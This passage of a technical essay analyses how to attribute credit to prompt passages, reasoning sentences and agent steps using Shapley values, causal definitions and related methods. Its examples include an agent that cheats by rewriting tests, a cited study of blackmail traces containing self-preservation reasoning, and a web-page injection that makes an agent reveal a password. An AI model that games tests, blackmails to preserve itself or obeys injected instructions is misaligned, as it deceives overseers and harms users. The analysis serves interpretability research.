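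The incomplete attributions for OLMoE were still useful. For 91 per cent of the output tokens, deleting tokens in the order of their shares lowered the score faster than deleting them at random, and for 78 per cent, restoring them in that order raised it faster. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with success on these tests (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), so it is better to test a ranking of the prompt's words directly than to judge it by the residual. A residual of 47 per cent does matter, however, for a claim that one word accounts for a fifth of the score.

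### Should completeness be required?

The best reason to require completeness is that it prevents double counting. Removing passage A from the prompt lowers the chance of cheating by 0.2, and removing B lowers it by 0.225. These drops add up to 0.425, but the two passages together raised the chance by only 0.275, because each drop includes the extra cheating that occurs only when both are present. With a dozen overlapping instructions, the excess could be many times the effect being explained, and readers would have no warning.

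Completeness also narrows the choice of method, because only the Shapley value satisfies it together with symmetry, linearity and dummy. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), other weighted averages of marginal contributions keep linearity and dummy but generally lose completeness and symmetry. Without completeness, an analyst has to justify the weights in some other way.

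A developer who is about to delete passage B, however, needs the figure of 0.225. B's Shapley share of 0.15 is an average over prompts with and without A, and nothing the developer can do to the actual prompt changes the rate of cheating by 0.15. The effects of single removals need not add up to the effect of removing both passages, because each measures a different change to the prompt. They do add up when the score is the log-probability of the agent's choices: removing A lowers the score by $\log 3$, removing B lowers it by $\log 4$, and removing both lowers it by $\log 12$. Whether completeness conflicts with asking what happens when one passage is removed therefore depends on the score.

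Shares can add up exactly and still be uninformative. Complete, linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. The word "share" can also mislead, because a share can be negative or larger than the whole. In a small example from the million-agent paper, three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the indicator is the variance. Their shares are −50, −50 and 200 per cent, which add up to 100.

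Completeness is worth requiring when someone presents numbers as shares of an outcome, but it is the wrong test for a ranking or for the effect of a single edit. Where it applies, the total should be the difference between two named scores, and the environment should be one of the players if it had any influence. Estimated shares usually won't add up exactly to the total. It is better to list the gap separately than to rescale the shares to remove it, because readers can see from a gap of 0.3 that the account is missing something, and rescaling would hide this.

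## Whether every step that matters gets credit, and no other

Completeness does not ensure that the right steps get the credit. Sensitivity requires that steps that make a difference get some credit, and the dummy axiom requires that steps that never make a difference get none. In a long run, sensitivity requires very little, while the dummy axiom depends on showing that a step never makes a difference, which no finite number of rollouts can establish.

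### How little sensitivity requires

The sensitivity axiom applies only when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one player. The usual baseline for a run differs from the run in many players, so the axiom places no condition on the shares.

Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, each with a 0.3 probability of success, and the score is the chance that at least one succeeds. The score is $1-0.7^{10}=0.972$ with all ten attempts and 0 with none. A method could give 0.972 to the first attempt and nothing to the other nine. The shares would be complete, and they would not violate sensitivity, because sensitivity applies only when the run differs from the baseline in one attempt, and here it differs in ten.

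The analyst can make the axiom apply by using a separate baseline for each attempt, with only that attempt missing. The score then falls to $1-0.7^9=0.960$, a loss of 0.012. Each attempt must therefore get some credit, but the amount is tiny.

| Measure | Each attempt | Sum over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the attempt to a run with no others | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.097 | 0.972 |
| Removing the attempt from the full run | 0.012 | 0.12 |

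Removing any one of the ten attempts makes little difference, so single removals don't show that the ten together matter. The Shapley value gives a more sensible figure because it also counts cases where few other attempts are present.

But the Shapley value can also give zero credit to a player that matters. In the running example, a passage C could raise the chance of cheating by 0.1 when passage A is absent and lower it by 0.1 when A is present. C arrives before A in half of all orders, so the two effects cancel and C's share is zero. A developer who deleted C, believing it had no effect, would see cheating rise because the actual prompt contains A. Sensitivity does not rule this out, because C is not the only passage missing from the baseline.

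### What it costs to detect a small effect

For a real agent, an analyst has to estimate the loss of 0.012 from two sets of rollouts, or arms, one with the attempt and one without it. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference equals two standard errors when each arm has

$$n=\frac{4\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rollouts. For 0.972 and 0.960 that is about 1,800 per arm, or roughly 20,000 to test all ten attempts against a shared full run. Even then the analyst would miss any given attempt about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to land below the two-standard-error line as above it.

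The more redundant attempts an agent makes, the harder it is to show that any single one contributed, and the number of rollouts needed rises steeply. If the agent makes twenty attempts, removing one lowers the score by only 0.0003, and detecting that takes about 66,000 rollouts per arm.

Other comparisons need far fewer rollouts. Removing five of the ten attempts at once lowers the score to 0.832, which about 35 rollouts per arm can detect. Adding one attempt to an otherwise empty run raises the score from 0 to 0.3, which about ten per arm can detect. An analyst who suspects redundancy should therefore remove steps in groups, or test a step with its likely substitutes already removed, before deciding that a step was unimportant.

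### Overdetermination and pre-emption

If three attempts succeed in a run, removing one of them changes nothing, because either of the others is enough. The outcome is overdetermined, so no attempt passes the "but-for" test used by lawyers, under which an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. At least two attempts succeed in 85 per cent of runs, and exactly one succeeds in 12 per cent. The removal effects in the table are small and sum to 0.12 because removing an attempt can change the outcome only when no other attempt succeeded.

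Pre-emption is slightly different, because one cause acts first and prevents a second sufficient cause from acting. Suppose the agent stops as soon as an attempt succeeds, and it succeeds on the third. Had that attempt failed, the seven remaining attempts would have had a 0.918 chance of producing a success. Resampling gives the third attempt's success an effect of only 0.082, although, according to the record, this attempt produced the result.

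Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on both problems under the name "actual causation", the study of what caused a particular event. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* begins with a legal example in which two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Most people, and many juries, would call fire A the cause, even though fire B would have destroyed the house anyway.

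Their remedy is to apply the but-for test under a contingency, meaning a hypothetical change to something else in the story. An event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables such that (a) the outcome fails to occur if the event is changed, and (b) the outcome still occurs if the event is left as it was, even when the analyst applies only some of those settings or returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
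3. No part of the event would satisfy the other conditions by itself.

If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest where one match is enough to start a fire, each match is a cause, because the fire would have depended on it if the other had not fallen. Likewise, in the run with three successful attempts, each of the three is a cause, because the outcome would depend on it if the other two failed. The seven failed attempts are not causes.

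Condition (b) handles pre-emption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw no longer counts, because setting "Billy's rock hits" back to its actual value, false, leaves his throw with no effect. The verdict therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage, because the argument is then about which model describes the situation better. An agent's log usually records which attempt ended the run, so the analyst has the variable needed to tell the cause from the pre-empted attempt.

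*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later simplified the test by allowing other variables to be frozen only at the values they actually had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we suppose that she did not throw and hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. For the agent that stopped after its third attempt, we hold fixed that it made no fourth attempt. If the third attempt had failed, the run would then have ended in failure, so the success of the third attempt is a cause.

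The simpler test gives a different answer for overdetermined outcomes, because the outcome does not depend on any one success when the others are held as they were. Only the three successful attempts together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds a probabilistic method on this version of the definition and uses overdetermination and pre-emption as its two main synthetic tests. It also describes a later account by Beckers, in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Each successful attempt is a cause on that account, because it suffices alone.

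The drawback of freezing is that the agent would rarely produce the imagined run, because an agent that had just failed for the third time would not normally stop there. Chockler and Halpern raise the same worry about the bottle: if Suzy does not throw and Billy's aim is perfect, it is odd to suppose that his rock misses. An investigator can use the frozen test to identify which attempt produced the result, but the resampling figure of 0.082 is the right one for predicting what would happen if someone blocked that attempt.

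### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no answers, whereas an attribution needs numbers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. An event that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 5–4 win each of the five winning votes is already decisive, and each voter has a responsibility of 1.

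The table compares these numbers with Shapley values, taking the winning votes, the throws or the attempts as the players.

| Case | Degree of responsibility | Sum | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 for each voter | 11/6 | 1/11 each |
| 5–4 vote | 1 for each winning voter | 5 | 1/5 each |
| Suzy and Billy | Suzy 1/2, Billy 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| Three of ten attempts succeed | 1/3 for each success | 1 | 1/3 for each success |

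Degrees of responsibility are not complete, since their sum can be well above or below the score. They do better than the Shapley value at giving credit only to steps that mattered. The Shapley value assigns half the credit to Billy, whose rock hit nothing. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which rules out credit only for players that could never matter. Billy's throw is a pre-empted cause, so it would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown.

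Degrees of responsibility also can't cancel out the way the two effects of passage C did, because they count changes instead of averaging gains and losses. For the same reason, they can't show whether a passage worked for or against the outcome in other circumstances.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as its expected responsibility, given what it knew or should have known before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets without knowing it. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same calculation, applied to the ten attempts before anyone knows which will succeed, gives each attempt 0.097, which is also its Shapley value. The two values match because one success is enough, and they would differ if the task needed two.

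### Which sentences matter in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models constantly repeat and check themselves, so their reasoning is normally redundant. *Thought Anchors* is the most detailed attempt to find out which sentences matter despite this redundancy. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences, and they stopped analysing each solution once more than 98 per cent of rollouts gave the same answer.

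Earlier researchers measured a sentence's importance by cutting the reasoning off after it and forcing the model to answer at once. By that measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most. But a calculation may be the inevitable result of a plan made several sentences earlier, and the plan gets no credit for it because the model is forced to answer before doing the calculation.

*Thought Anchors* lets the model finish instead. Let $S$ be the original sentence, $T$ the sentence that replaces it when the model redraws from that point, and $A$ the final answer. *Resampling importance* is the distance between the distribution of answers after a redraw and the distribution when $S$ stays:

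$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A\mid T)\,\|\,p(A\mid S)\,\bigr].$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *Counterfactual importance* is the same quantity computed only from redraws in which $T$ means something different from $S$. The researchers used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median for their data.

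The unfiltered measure should underestimate the effect of sentences that keep coming back, although the paper suggests it may overestimate it. If a paraphrase leads to the same answers as the original, mixing paraphrases into the redraws can only bring the two distributions closer together, just as repeats shrank the effect of inspecting the test file in the running example.

With the filter, sentences that plan, express uncertainty or go back over earlier work had the highest importance. Calculations and recalled facts had less, although they made up 33 and 20 per cent of all sentences. Statements of the final answer had the least. A smaller model based on Llama showed a similar pattern.

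One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started towards the answer 20, reasoning that five base-16 digits take four bits each, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. At sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of rollouts that ended correctly rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point did not reveal the change, because the model had only decided what to calculate.

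The filter can leave few rollouts, and according to the paper, estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten redraws differ from the original. The estimates are also biased upward, because a divergence can never be negative and so random errors do not average out. With 100 rollouts on each side and two possible answers, a sentence with no effect would still score about 0.01 on average, or about 0.055 if only ten redraws were usable. Sentences that set up the problem or carry out calculations lose the most redraws to the filter, so this bias inflates their scores most. Plans and doubts still scored higher than calculations, which makes that finding more credible.

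The researchers compared these results with two methods that examine the model's internals. Some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model uses, concentrate on a few sentences, which again tended to be plans, expressions of doubt and checks. The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the change in every later sentence. The resulting map of influences agreed with the resampling map in 19 of 20 solutions, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct influence, while resampling also includes influence that passes through intermediate sentences.

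### Self-correction

*Thought Anchors* acknowledges that it leaves open both independent sufficient causes and errors that the model later corrects. Self-correction works like pre-emption when the model restates an idea that the analyst has deleted, because the restatement is the backup cause.

Macar and colleagues applied their repeated resampling, which also removes a sentence's restatements, to 20 blackmail traces from each of four models. With a single redraw, all types of sentence had roughly similar importance, so the results didn't show what drove the decision. When the content was redrawn until it no longer reappeared, planning sentences stood out, while sentences about self-preservation scored only 0.001 to 0.003. The self-preservation content was also easy to remove, usually taking one to four redraws.

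The result depends on how the analyst keeps the idea from reappearing. Suppose half of all rollouts end in blackmail, and a sentence planning it appears later in 90 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the rest. An analyst who kept only the rollouts without such a sentence would find blackmail in 10 per cent of them. The original sentence would appear to account for the drop from 50 to 10 per cent even if it had no effect, because rollouts that are not heading for blackmail rarely contain a plan for it. Redrawing the sentence each time it reappears, and keeping every rollout however it ends, avoids this error.

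*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, an alternative to resampling that takes less compute. It holds the generated text fixed and fits a causal model of how each part depends on earlier parts. Because it can use interventions that remove several sentences at once, it could detect two sentences that can each stand in for the other, which the one-at-a-time removals in *Thought Anchors* would miss. But because the text is fixed, it cannot show whether the language model would have put a missing idea back.

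### An audit of common credit signals

Developers who train agents also want to know which steps mattered, so they can reward them. Running thousands of rollouts per step takes too much compute, so they use signals that need less. One is another language model's rating of each step. A second, called implicit credit, compares the probability the agent's model assigns to its own action with and without being given the run's outcome. A third is the model's confidence in the action.

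In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested these signals against measured effects. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each of 2,034 decisions in 50 runs, Zhang restored the situation, replayed the original action at least three times, and tried four model-proposed alternatives three times each. Zhang defined an action's effect as its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives.

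In the August 2026 version, no signal identified the important steps better than chance. Within a run, the median rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.02 for implicit credit and 0.11 for the judge, and neither was distinguishable from the correlation for the same scores in shuffled order. The judge got the direction of the effect right 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. Implicit credit mostly reflected how fluent the action was (rank correlation 0.75), and knowledge of the outcome added nothing.

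Only 30.5 per cent of the decisions with enough alternatives had a measurable effect, but Zhang does not conclude that the rest had no effect. At 1,184 decisions, every rollout failed, whichever action the agent took. Three failures in a row are weak evidence, since an action with a 0.632 chance of success fails three times in a row in 5 per cent of cases ($0.368^3\approx0.05$). They rule out only effects larger than 0.632.

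The 30.5 per cent could also be wrong in the other direction. Zhang counted any non-zero estimate as an effect, but with so few rollouts, chance will produce many non-zero estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero at only 24 of 1,768 decisions.

A later version of the paper remeasured 172 of the decisions twice, with 16 rollouts for each action. The two new sets of effects had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with each other, and one of them had a correlation of 0.06 with the original measurements. When repeated measurements agree so poorly, even a signal that tracked the true effects could score close to chance. Using a different statistical test, the later version also found that the judge's small correlation was real, and it concluded that the evidence did not settle whether the signals help to choose which step to change.

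So the audit gives developers good reason to distrust these signals, but it does not prove that they are uninformative. It also could not measure the steps at which the agent's behaviour was most fixed. The model did not propose four different alternatives at 13 per cent of decisions (27 per cent for a Llama model), and the analysis excluded those decisions, even though an investigator may be looking for such habits.

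### Showing that a step did nothing

To show that a player is a dummy, an analyst would have to test it with every combination of the other players. Ten players require 512 checks, and the 144 sentences of an average *Thought Anchors* solution require more than any computer could run. Each check also gives only an estimate of the player's effect, so no number of rollouts can show that the effect is exactly zero. If the chance of the outcome is near one half, estimating an effect to within ±0.05 takes about 770 rollouts per arm, and estimating it to within ±0.01 takes about 19,000.

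True dummies, meaning steps with exactly no effect, are probably rare. A language model computes each token from all the text before it, so even a greeting will usually shift later probabilities very slightly. An axiom about dummies would then apply to almost nothing. People who ask whether a step mattered want to know whether its effect was large enough to care about.

Both axioms can be restated so that an experiment can test them. Let $\Delta_i(S)$ be the change in the score when player $i$ joins the group $S$. The analyst chooses in advance which groups to test, the smallest effect $\delta$ worth finding, and two acceptable error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

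- *Statistical sensitivity*: if $\Delta_i(S)$ is at least $\delta$ in size for some tested group, the method reports an effect of player $i$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.
- *Statistical dummy*: if $\Delta_i(S)$ is zero for every tested group, the method reports an effect of player $i$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

An effect can be reported as negligible when its whole confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. If the interval includes zero but also extends past $\delta$, the effect should be reported as "unresolved". Nearly all the zeros in Zhang's audit are of this second kind. A list of shares should distinguish steps with no detected effect from steps shown to have a negligible one, since both may appear as 0.

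The choice of groups matters as much as the error rates. With $\delta=0.05$, each of the ten attempts is negligible if the analyst only tests removing it from the full run. If the analyst also tests adding each attempt to the empty run, each has an effect of 0.3. An analyst can't test every group, but can state which groups a claim of "no effect" covers.

Longer runs also produce more false alarms. At $\alpha=0.05$, an average solution of 144 sentences would yield about seven spurious effects even if no sentence mattered. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of sentences prevents this, but requires about two and a half times as many rollouts to keep the same chance (say, 80 per cent) of finding a real effect.

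Developers of a method can check both properties by adding players whose effects they know. A passage that the software removes before the model reads the prompt has zero effect, so a method that often reports an effect for it fails the dummy test. To test sensitivity, developers can add a step after which the environment raises the task's chance of failure by a known amount, and count how often the method detects that step.

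## Whether interchangeable steps deserve equal shares

Symmetry is easy to accept for players that act together. If two of them have the same effect in every combination with the others, nothing in the score justifies favouring either. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties have the 51 votes needed to pass a law, and no party can pass one alone, so all three get a Shapley value of 1/3. Even the party with 2 seats gets an equal share, because the score depends only on whether the law passes, and for that purpose the parties are interchangeable.

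The passages of a prompt also act together, because the model reads all of them before it does anything. But the steps of a run happen in sequence, and an earlier step can cause a later one. Two steps can therefore have the same effect on the score but play different roles in the run.

### What "interchangeable" means

Two players are interchangeable if swapping them never changes the function. The usual symmetry axiom, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau call weak symmetry, requires interchangeable players to get equal shares only when their values are equal. Strong symmetry requires equal shares at every input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that strong symmetry is incompatible with completeness, dummy and linearity.

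Their proof also works for an agent that attempts a task twice and is scored on the number of successes. Swapping the two attempts never changes the score. Suppose the first attempt succeeded, the second failed, and the baseline is a run with no successes. The score is the sum of one part for each attempt. Completeness and dummy give the first attempt all of the first part, which is 1, and give both attempts 0 from the second part. By linearity the shares are 1 and 0, but strong symmetry requires 1/2 each. Two steps are therefore interchangeable only if they match in what they did in this run as well as in kind.

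### Two triggers

Suppose an agent rewrites the tests if it receives either of two messages. Each message arrives with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and both arrived in the run being explained.

Before the run, the chance of cheating was 0.75. The first message raised it to 1 and the second could not raise it further, so the telescoping identity gives the first message 0.25 and the second 0. The Shapley value, computed from a baseline that contains neither message, gives each 1/2, because whichever message is added first raises the score from 0 to 1.

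These answers differ in both baseline and order. The table separates the two choices.

| Baseline | Order of arrival only | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message (score 0) | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Messages left to chance (score 0.75) | 0.25 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.125 |

One argument for assigning credit by order of arrival is that the first message already settled the outcome. Averaging over both orders includes a history that never happened, in which the second message came first. Someone watching the run would also have seen the risk jump at the first message and not change at the second.

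But an operator who sees that the second message has a share of 0 may mistakenly decide not to block it. Blocking either message alone in future runs lowers the rate of cheating from 0.75 to 0.5. If the messages had arrived in the opposite order, their shares would have swapped, even though the agent would have done the same thing.

The better answer depends on when the agent acts, which neither calculation takes into account. If it cheats as soon as a message arrives, the first message caused the cheating and pre-empted the second, so giving half the credit to the second is as wrong as giving half to Billy's rock. If the agent reads both messages before deciding, the outcome is overdetermined. The order of the messages then shows only when the cheating became predictable, so equal shares are more sensible.

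Dividing the total in order of time gives the first step everything when either step is enough to make the run go wrong, but gives the last step most of it when both are necessary. Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial run of the second kind, in which a redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, so the total to divide is $1-0.3^2=0.91$. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two necessary steps and about 0 for a third step that played no part. In order of time, the first step would get $0.3-0.09=0.21$ and the second 0.7.

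### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst choose how much each order counts. If $\pi$ is an order of the players and $w(\pi)$ its weight, with the weights summing to 1, the share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{players up to and including } i)-v(\text{players before } i)\bigr].$$

Weighting every order equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. Any other weights still satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, but not symmetry. With unequal weights, the analyst can use what is known about causes by giving zero weight to every order that puts an effect before its cause.

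One argument against symmetry concerns redundant features. Two features that are equally informative in every context usually determine each other. If the analyst knows that one causes the other, they may want to give all the credit to the cause, which symmetry forbids.

In a run where each step can influence all later ones, only one order of the steps is allowed, and the asymmetric values reduce to the telescoping identity. The values are more useful when several agents work in parallel. Steps that could not have influenced each other still share credit evenly, while the rest are credited in the order they happened.

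Frye and colleagues applied a strict time order to a model that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 measurements. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 measurements, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Seizures usually last for at least half a minute, so a seizure normally fills the whole recording, and the opening has no special medical significance. The early measurements got the credit because the later ones mostly repeated them. As a check, the researchers trained separate models on only the first part of each recording, and their accuracy closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values. These values therefore show correctly how soon the model has enough evidence, but they would mislead a doctor who took them to show where the seizure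 is.

Putting the effect before the cause can also be useful, because it isolates whatever influence of the cause does not pass through that effect. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women got in, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second version, men also benefited more often from referrals that the data did not record, yet the admission rates were nearly the same, at 64 and 36 per cent. When department came before gender, gender got a share of about zero in the first version and a clearly non-zero share in the second.

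The same test works in the running example, with passage B and the agent's inspection of the file as the players and passage A always in the prompt. The chance of cheating is 0.075 without B and 0.3 with it. Once the agent has inspected the file, the chance is 0.375 with or without B. Adding the players in causal order gives B 0.225 and the inspection 0.075. The reverse order gives the inspection 0.3 and B 0, which confirms that B raises the chance of cheating only by making the agent inspect the file.

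### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, argue that one can use causal knowledge without giving up symmetry. They keep the average over all orders and change the score instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The notation $do$ means that the analyst forces the players in $S$ to take their actual values. The absent players then respond as they would in the world, so causes affect their effects but not the other way round. All the Shapley axioms still hold for this score. In the running example, averaging over the two orders gives passage B 0.1125 and the inspection 0.1875. Heskes and colleagues also divide each share into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through other players. Here, B's share is entirely indirect.

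The main example for the causal values is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, which predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October 2012 and about 6,200 for a day in December, both at roughly 13 degrees. Ordinary shares, which ignore causal links, attributed both predictions to the temperature. Asymmetric values credited mainly the season. The causal values credited both temperature and season, so they explained the two days differently. This makes sense because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

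Forcing matters when two steps have a common cause. Suppose a passage in the prompt makes an agent write a worried comment and later open a file. If the passage is not among the players, the comment predicts that the agent will open the file, and asymmetric values as Frye and colleagues compute them, with conditional removal, would credit the comment for that prediction. If the analyst instead forces the comment and reruns the agent, the comment gets credit only for what it changes.

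Heskes and colleagues also found that asymmetric values can jump when the analyst adds a causal link with no strength. Consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two random binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, the symmetric shares are 1/4 each. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2, because knowing only the first input does not change the expected output. A log of an agent's run gives the order of the steps but not which steps influenced which, so an analyst who relies on the log alone will add many links with no strength.

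Still, Heskes and colleagues think asymmetric values, computed with forced changes, may be preferable to symmetric ones when there is a clear temporal order. They cite psychological work suggesting that people judge causes by imagining different orders of events, and other work suggesting that people mostly blame the root cause in a chain of events.

Both methods need some causal knowledge. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user supplies a partial causal order and, for causal values, also specifies which groups of features have a hidden common cause. With agents, an analyst can often rerun the system instead of assuming the causal structure.

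### Credit for links instead of steps

Suppose a web page contains an instruction to reveal a password. An agent copies the instruction into its notes, later reads the notes, and reveals the password. Each event makes the next certain, and none of this would have happened without the page. Asymmetric values assign 1 to the page and 0 to the note, although deleting the note would have prevented the leak. Causal values assign 1/2 to each. If the agent copies the note into a second file and acts on that copy, causal values assign 1/3 each to the page, the note and the second file. The page's share falls only because the log lists one more of its effects.

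*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) makes both criticisms and proposes giving credit to the links of a causal diagram. The method follows the links from the original causes to the outcome, one path at a time. When a path changes the score, every link on it gets credit for the full change. The method then averages each link's credit over the possible orders of the paths. In the password case there is only one path, so each link on it gets 1, however many copies the agent makes.

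Completeness now applies to cuts, which are lines across the diagram that separate the original causes from the outcome. For any cut, the shares of the links that cross it sum to the change in score. Wang and colleagues add boundary consistency, an axiom that gives a link the same share whichever cut it crosses. Symmetry is no longer a separate axiom, because the even average over orders takes its place.

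| Method | Web page | Note | What it gives up | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each text changed alone | 0 | 1 | Indirect effects | Shows what the final action relied on |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 1 | 0 | Symmetry | Credits the origin |
| Causal Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | No axiom, but shares shrink as the log lists more effects | Credits both without fixing an order |
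| Shapley Flow | 1 for the link to the note | 1 for the link from the note to the leak | A single list of shares for the steps that sums to the score | Shows the route |

Shapley Flow suits this case well, but it needs a complete causal diagram. In a chain of reasoning, any sentence can influence any later one, so 144 sentences have 10,296 possible links. To remove one link, the analyst must feed the old version of a sentence to one later step and the actual version to every other step. This is feasible for messages between a few agents but much harder within one long text.

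### One message or two sentences

In the two-trigger example, with neither message as the baseline, the second message might consist of two sentences, both of which the agent must read before it acts on that message. An analyst who treats each sentence as a player has three players. Both sentences come before the first message in a third of all orders, and in the rest the first message brings about the outcome. The first message's share is therefore 2/3, and each sentence gets 1/6. The second message's total share has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, though the agent's behaviour has not changed. If the second message had ten necessary sentences, its total share would be 1/11.

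Splitting can also raise a share. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies markets that pay providers of training data their Shapley values. If two providers' data are useful only together, each gets 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, so that all three sets are necessary, each account gets 1/3 and that provider gets 2/3 in total. No payment rule can give every reported account its exact Shapley value and also prevent providers from gaining by such splits. The software that cuts a language model's text into pieces has the same effect, even if nobody intends it.

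Other weights do not solve the problem. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions to every group of other players, weighting each group equally. In the data market, a provider's total Banzhaf value stays at 1/2 after a split into two, but falls to 3/8 after a split into three.

Burnat and Davidson instead group the pieces first and treat each group as one player. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, does this and also divides each group's share among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as a Shapley value that uses only those orders in which the members of each group follow one another directly. Suppose there are $m$ groups and player $i$ belongs to group $k$, which has $s$ members. Let $R$ be a set of $r$ other groups, $Q_R$ all their members, and $T$ a set of $t$ other players from group $k$. The share of player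 $i$ is

$$\omega_i=\sum_{R}\sum_{T}\frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\bigr].$$

In *Dimensions of Power* (2026), groups join "all or nothing", while players inside a group join one at a time. In the example, the first message again gets 1/2, and the two sentences of the second message get 1/4 each. The second message's total stays at 1/2 no matter how finely the analyst divides the message.

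The Owen value gives up symmetry between members of different groups. If an outcome needs three sentences, two of them in the same message, all three are interchangeable in the score, but the two that share a message get 1/4 each and the other gets 1/2. The method also takes less computation. With twelve sentences in four groups of three, it needs 208 combinations instead of all 4,096.

### Tokens, sentences, steps and agents

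Researchers have chosen different units for dividing credit. *SalaMAnder* (2025) uses the mathematical expressions in a chain of reasoning, on the grounds that they keep their meaning across contexts. *SkillShapley* (2026) uses blocks of the written instructions that teach an agent a skill. *SCAR* (2025), a method for training language models, can use grammatical phrases and relies on the Owen value to save computation.

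Shares at one level need not add up to shares at the next. Symmetry applies to whichever units the analyst treats as players, whether tokens, sentences or agents, so an agent that writes a hundred sentences is one player in one analysis and a hundred in another. Nesting the units avoids this conflict, because the tokens of a sentence divide the sentence's share and the sentences of a step divide the step's share. Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to such hierarchies in 1989, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) applies the idea to nested regions of an image. But the analyst must still choose the top level. In their sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues separate decisions from the patient's condition and use the Shapley value only among the decision-makers, so symmetry never applies between a clinician and a blood pressure reading.

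For small teams of agents, the choice of grouping may matter little if one only wants to rank the agents. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value, which takes account of which agents communicate, using teams of four to six agents on four kinds of task. The average rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.76 to 1, although the sizes of the shares differed.

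Duplicate agents are harder to handle. In one of these teams, two agents had the same role and the second added nothing to the results. Removing one agent at a time gave most of the team a score near zero, and the resulting ranking agreed poorly with the Shapley ranking (correlations of 0.10 to 0.50). The Shapley value credits duplicates, but it can understate the role they share. If a task needs a programmer and someone to write emails, each gets half the credit. If a second email writer joins, the programmer gets 2/3 and the email writers get 1/6 each, so the email role's combined share falls to 1/3 although the task needs it as much as before.

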